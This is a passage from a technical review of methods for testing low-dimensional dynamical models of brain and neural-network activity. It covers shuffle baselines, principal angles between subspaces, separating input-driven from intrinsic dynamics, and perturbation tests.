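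Another baseline is to shuffle the time steps within each run and refit every method. Refitting matters because a search over many planes can find apparent dynamics in a finite sample of noise. Chen and colleagues shuffled recordings from mice and people this way and found much weaker, disorganised rotation in the shuffled data. PCA returns the same subspace after shuffling, but its forecasts should fail on shuffled test runs. If they don't, information has probably leaked between the training and test sets. A claim about rotation also needs the smooth control described earlier.

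Wu and colleagues trained a recurrent network on learners' histories in shuffled order, then tested it on histories in the right order. Its estimates of the two variables still had correlations of 0.80 and 0.94 with the true values. When each prediction started from the true state, the predicted motion had a correlation of 0.81 with the real motion. But when each prediction started from the network's own estimate, the correlation was −0.42, compared with 0.69 for a network trained on histories in the right order. A test that always restarts from the true state would have missed this failure.

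### Angles between subspaces

Two methods can have similar scores because they found the same subspace or because different subspaces work equally well. Principal angles distinguish these cases. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of the principal angles. These angles are all 0° if the subspaces are identical and all 90° if they are orthogonal.

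It is best to report all the angles, because their average can hide a shared direction. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise orthogonal have angles of 0° and 90°, which average to 45°.

The angles expected by chance between two subspaces also depend on their number of dimensions. For two random k-dimensional subspaces of an n-dimensional space, the average squared cosine of the principal angles is k/n. With 768 units, typical angles are about 83° for ten dimensions and 45° for 384.

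Kumar and colleagues checked that the angles between their feedback-control subspaces and PCA's stayed large when they started their search from different points. A similar check is to fit one method separately to each half of the data. If the two resulting subspaces differ as much as the subspaces from the two methods do, the data are too limited to show a difference between the methods.

The angles between two subspaces don't depend on how activity is distributed. If two units always have nearly the same activity, the directions along unit 1 and unit 2 are 90° apart but carry nearly the same signal. Canonical correlations between the activity's coordinates in the two subspaces detect this similarity, so both the angles and the correlations are worth computing.

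### When the methods agree

Chen and colleagues also trained a 64-unit recurrent network to respond after a randomly timed cue. They fitted RCA, PCA and jPCA to the network's activity without a cue, then measured how steeply the strength of its response varied across the plane each method found. The slopes were nearly equal, at 0.268 for RCA, 0.254 for PCA and 0.255 for jPCA, though RCA's was steeper than the slopes for all 1,000 random planes.

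They suggest that the network is low-dimensional because its task is simple, so different methods may find the same plane. This is plausible, and measuring the angles between the three planes would test it directly. The slopes measure how the state before a cue relates to the response, so they do not show that activity could be forecast equally well from all three planes.

The evidence from the tutoring study is more mixed on whether the predictive state lies along the leading principal components. In the main network, the first two components held 33.0% of the variance and aligned mostly with the two learner variables. But the training had explicitly rewarded the network for predicting those variables, so Wu and colleagues trained two controls, one only to predict future events and the other only to predict the accuracy of answers.

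A linear map could recover the two variables from both controls, but less of this information lay along their leading components. For the variable that tracks whether activity matched the learner's needs, the best-matching of the first 16 components had a correlation of 0.62 in the main network, 0.59 in the control that predicted future events and 0.29 in the control that predicted accuracy. How well the variables aligned with high-variance directions therefore depended on what the network had learned to do.

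The two variables were also not a complete state. A model of the motion based only on the network's two estimates had a correlation of 0.57 with the real motion, compared with 0.72 for a model based on all of the network's activity.

### Predictable inputs

A network's activity can be predictable because its input is predictable, even if the network retains nothing. *Modeling and dissociation of intrinsic and input-driven neural population dynamics underlying behavior* (Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi, 2024) gives the example of someone following a moving target with their hand. If the target moves up and down once a second, activity in the motor cortex will also rise and fall once a second. A model that leaves out the target may attribute this rhythm to the motor cortex itself, although the rhythm would slow down if the target did.

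A simple calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose a network keeps half of its activity at each step and receives an input that keeps 90% of its value:

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t)

u(t+1) = 0.9 u(t) + noise.

The autocorrelation of x is (0.5 + 0.9)/(1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.97. A model fitted to x alone would give a decay time of about 28 steps, while the network's own decay time is 1.4 steps. None of the scores or baselines above would reveal this discrepancy, because the forecasts are accurate for this input. Regressing x(t+1) on both x(t) and u(t) recovers the correct coefficient of 0.5 on x(t).

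When the inputs are unknown but repeat from trial to trial, researchers can use what Mante calls residual dynamics. The method subtracts the average trajectory for each task condition and models the remaining differences between trials. If the input is the same on every trial, it cancels:

δ(t+1) = A(t) δ(t) + noise,

where δ is the difference from the average and A(t) can change over time. Measurement noise would make the fitted eigenvalues too small, so the method first predicts each δ(t) from earlier residuals and uses the predictions to fit A(t).

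In simulations of three rival models of decision-making, strong inputs made the overall patterns of motion almost the same, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.99. The residual dynamics differed much more, with similarities of 0.02 to 0.58. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that reported decisions with eye movements, the residual dynamics were stable throughout. These dynamics suggested that the strong rotation during eye movements came from other brain areas. An analyst who fitted a transition matrix to the average trajectories would have attributed that rotation to the prefrontal cortex.

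Computing residuals does not remove inputs that vary from trial to trial. If those variations last for several steps, they lengthen the apparent decay time, just as u(t) did above. If the recorded area has no dynamics of its own, the residual dynamics are those of its input.

Vahidi and colleagues instead include measured inputs in the model. Their method, IPSID, extends preferential subspace identification, described earlier. It predicts future behaviour from past inputs as well as past activity, and accounts for the effect of future inputs.

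A test of IPSID used a simulated brain with an oscillating input and four latent dimensions, two of which drove behaviour. IPSID estimated the eigenvalues of those two dimensions with an error of 0.00083 times their average size. Three methods that ignored the input, the behaviour or both had errors from 0.75 to 1.1 times that size. The methods that ignored the input gave eigenvalues shifted towards those of the input.

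They then applied IPSID to recordings from three monkeys doing two cursor-control tasks, with the task instructions as the measured input. The dynamics related to behaviour were largely similar across animals and tasks, while the overall neural dynamics were not. One would expect this if IPSID had removed much of the task's influence, but the true dynamics are unknown and they did not measure other inputs to the motor cortex. *BRAID* extends the approach to nonlinear dynamics and adds a forecasting objective to help separate those dynamics from the inputs.

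Language models allow a more direct test because researchers control all the text. They can give a model two different openings followed by the same continuation, so any difference in activations during the continuation must come from the openings. But the activation vector at one token need not carry that information forward to the next, because attention can retrieve it from the opening at every token.

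*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) uses a method to separate input-driven from self-generated change in brain recordings and five transformers. It argues that such direct tests are necessary because a feedforward network can reproduce the behaviour of any recurrent network, so matching a system's outputs cannot show how its activity evolves.

### Interventions

Changing the activity directly can show whether a model that forecasts well also has the right cause. The test has four steps:

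1. Run the network normally and record its activity.
2. Run it again with the same inputs and random numbers, but add a small displacement Va inside the subspace at one step.
3. After h steps, compare the difference between the two runs with the model's forecast, DMʰa.
4. Repeat with displacements of the same size outside the subspace. If the subspace has closed dynamics, these should have no effect on the kept coordinates.

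The earlier non-normal example, in which a slow direction drives a fast one, shows why the last step matters. If we keep only the first principal component, the fitted model has M = 0.47. The table shows how a displacement of length one affects the kept coordinate.

| Steps later | Inside: forecast | Inside: actual | Outside: forecast | Outside: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 1.12 |
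| 2 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0 | 1.15 |

After one step, the model's forecast is exactly right for the displacement inside the subspace. The displacement outside the subspace changes the kept coordinate more than twice as much, but the model predicts no change. The model therefore misses the discarded direction's influence on the kept one. This test needs no data on how often activity moves in the discarded direction, so it can reveal an influence that is too rare to affect a forecast score.

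A displacement of length one may be ordinary along a high-variance direction and far outside the normal range along a low-variance one. Using the same length in every direction measures influence per unit of activity, while scaling each displacement to the standard deviation along its direction measures the influence of typical activity. Reporting both avoids confusing the two. Starting with small displacements and increasing them also shows where a linear forecast stops working.

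A separate test is to remove activity by setting coordinates to their average. Doing this to the kept coordinates tests whether the network needs them, and doing it to all the others tests whether the kept ones are enough. Removing a plane from the sentiment network and J-lens directions from a language model, as described earlier, showed that some computations needed those directions, but not that the directions were enough on their own.

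Activity outside the directions that encode a task can also affect the dynamics in models of the brain. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* fitted a recurrent network to large-scale recordings and separated the directions aligned with stimuli, choices and movements from those orthogonal to them. As its title states, the orthogonal directions drive the decision trajectories. A subspace chosen only for how well it encodes the task would omit this source of motion.

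Intervening on a fitted network tests the fitted model, not the brain. Mante argues that residual dynamics quantitatively predict the effects of small perturbations in any direction. Experimenters could compare these predictions with the effects of stimulating neurons. In an artificial network, the same comparison takes only two runs.
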